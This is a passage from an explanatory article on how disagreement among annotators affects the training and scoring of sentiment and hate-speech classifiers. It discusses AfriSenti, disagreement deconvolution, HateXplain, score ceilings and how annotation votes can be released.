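Macro-F1 averaged over twelve AfriSenti languages rose from 42.7 with majority labels to 55.1 with the multi-label version of this method. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gain comes from four languages in which the standard model seems to have failed to train. In Mozambican Portuguese, 66% of labels are neutral, so a program that always answers "neutral" gets a macro-F1 of 26.5, exactly the standard model's reported score. The standard model's scores in Pidgin (23.5), Yorùbá (21.9) and Kinyarwanda (19.2) are also almost exactly what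 a program would get by always giving the same answer. In a separate comparison, the Yorùbá model got 51.9, so the failures probably came from particular training runs. The baselines in *AfriSenti*, also trained on single gold labels, scored far higher in all four languages.

In the other eight languages, the standard model averaged 52.6 and the clustered multi-label model 48.3. This comparison is unfair to clustering because it leaves out the standard model's failures but keeps the clustered model's bad results, such as 37.1 in Igbo, where the standard model scored 72.2. But it shows that the average gain of 12 points can't be credited to preserving annotators' perspectives. Belay and colleagues also scored every model against majority labels, which is an odd test for a method meant to keep minority readings.

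Neither approach works for a person who has labeled nothing yet. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes annotators by their demographics and their answers to a survey about online content. On an offensiveness scale from 0 to 4, this reduced the average error in predicting one person's rating from 0.88 to 0.69. Either kind of information alone gave 0.79, so a builder could skip the more intrusive demographic questions and still get about half of the improvement.

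### Scoring one decision against many people

A company that uses a sentiment program often needs one answer per tweet. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) objects to soft labels because a video platform, for example, must decide whether to show adverts on a video, and a model that perfectly predicts the split in annotators' votes can still make decisions many users reject. The paper proposes scoring the single decision against each annotator separately, after removing votes that people wouldn't stand by.

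They call the label that a person would give most often, if they could label the same item many times afresh, that person's primary label. The procedure estimates how often votes differ from it. With two labels, someone who labels an item twice gives the same answer if both votes match the primary label or both differ from it. If *f* is the chance that a vote differs and *r* is how often people contradict themselves, then

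$$1 - r = (1-f)^2 + f^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

The next step corrects the vote shares. If *s* is a label's share of the votes and *K* is the number of labels, its corrected share is

$$s^* = \frac{\max\left(s - \frac{f}{K-1},\, 0\right)}{1 - \frac{Kf}{K-1}}.$$

Correcting for a flip rate of 10% changes the exam tweet's label shares from 50/30/20 to 53/29/18. On a toxic-comment dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments with 55 to 60% agreement, which gives a flip rate of 17.6%. If six of ten people call such a comment toxic, the formula raises that share from 60% to about 65%. The final step is to draw at least ten labels per item from the corrected shares and score the model's decision against all of them.

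Gordon and colleagues first scored an imaginary model that always gives the majority label and would have a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark.

| Task and measure | Against raw votes | Against corrected votes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles, accuracy | 0.491 | 0.626 |
| Adult content, accuracy | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| Object recognition, accuracy | 0.901 | 0.911 |
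| Word meanings, accuracy | 0.987 | 0.997 |

ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. One toxic comment classifier's ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726, and its recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499.

The imaginary model's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could achieve, but its recall and ROC AUC are not, although Gordon and colleagues describe all three scores that way. The real classifier's recall of 0.499 is above the imaginary model's 0.494, and a program that calls every comment toxic has a recall of 1. A model that ranks comments by how many people would object to them would get a higher ROC AUC than the imaginary model, which only answers yes or no.

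The method works best with repeat labels, which few tweet datasets have. Without them, the method estimates the flip rate by predicting each person's votes from those of similar people. On the adult-content data, this estimate was 0.226, compared with 0.054 from repeat labels. In a test on comments that some annotators had rated at least three times, the correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy between single votes and annotators' most common answers. It is safer to report the raw and corrected scores together, as in the table.

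Label shares help a company even when it must make one decision about each tweet. A bank looking for complaints could flag every tweet that at least 15% of readers would find negative, which would catch the exam tweet although its most common label is positive. A model can also return a set of labels. Riedler and colleagues did this with conformal prediction, which uses labeled examples to decide how many labels to include so that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate. For the exam tweet, the set "positive or neutral" covers the answers of 80% of readers.

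### Separate scores for unanimous and split items

The easiest addition is to split the test set by annotator agreement and report a score for each part. In the McGill data, the classifier did far better on unanimous tweets than on ones the annotators disagreed on. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) also separates the two groups, because an overall average can hide differences between them.

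In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) applied it to HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three people each labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained one model on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. "Boundary" posts are those whose annotators split between hate speech and offensive.

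| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy, split posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy, boundary posts | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

The overall scores are almost identical and don't show the gap of at least 22 points between unanimous and split posts. Neither alternative significantly improved accuracy at the boundary, but they made the models less confident in their wrong answers there, which the researchers count as better calibration. But averaging 106 outputs tends to lower confidence everywhere, so a fuller test would also compare confidence on the correct answers.

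The lack of improvement may say little about the models. Suppose a share *s* of people would call a boundary post hate speech and the rest would call it offensive. Among panels of three that split two to one, the majority chooses hate speech with probability

$$\frac{3s^2(1-s)}{3s^2(1-s) + 3s(1-s)^2} = s.$$

If opinion on a post is 60/40, even a perfect model matches the majority label only 60% of the time when the panel splits. The three models scored between 55% and 61%, so they could be close to the ceiling on these posts. A benchmark that reports a score for split items should therefore report the ceiling too, or readers will mistake unpredictable labels for a weak model.

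Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the disagreement doesn't come from carelessness. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and the highlights overlapped about as much between annotators who chose different labels (0.586 on average) as between those who chose the same one (0.568). This is consistent with people drawing the line between hateful and offensive in different places, but someone who misses a joke would highlight the same words too. The researchers recommend replacing the hate/offensive choice with a scale, such as 1 to 5. Annotators would probably give identical answers less often on such a scale, so a fair test would have to measure how far apart their ratings are.

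### Releasing the votes and stating a range

Outsiders who have the votes can compute everything above except the repeat labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of release: only the final label, the distribution of votes, each vote with an anonymous annotator number, and each vote with information about the annotator. The second level is enough for soft labels and separate scores by how much annotators agreed. Predicting individual votes, clustering annotators and checking for careless ones require the third.

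They recommend at least the third level, along with documentation of how the builders recruited annotators and assigned texts to them. They recommend releasing demographic information only when builders can do so responsibly. Survey and demographic answers can together single out an annotator even without a name. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of these answers belonged to more than one annotator.

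Finally, a benchmark can state its ceiling as a range next to the score. This takes three steps:

1. Name the scoring protocol.
2. Report plain accuracy under that protocol, even if the leaderboard uses macro-F1.
3. Publish the held-out and naive estimates of the ceiling, with confidence intervals.

For the McGill tweets, an entry might read "accuracy against one random vote 0.70, ceiling between 0.67 and 0.78". The model could then be at the ceiling or up to eight points below it.
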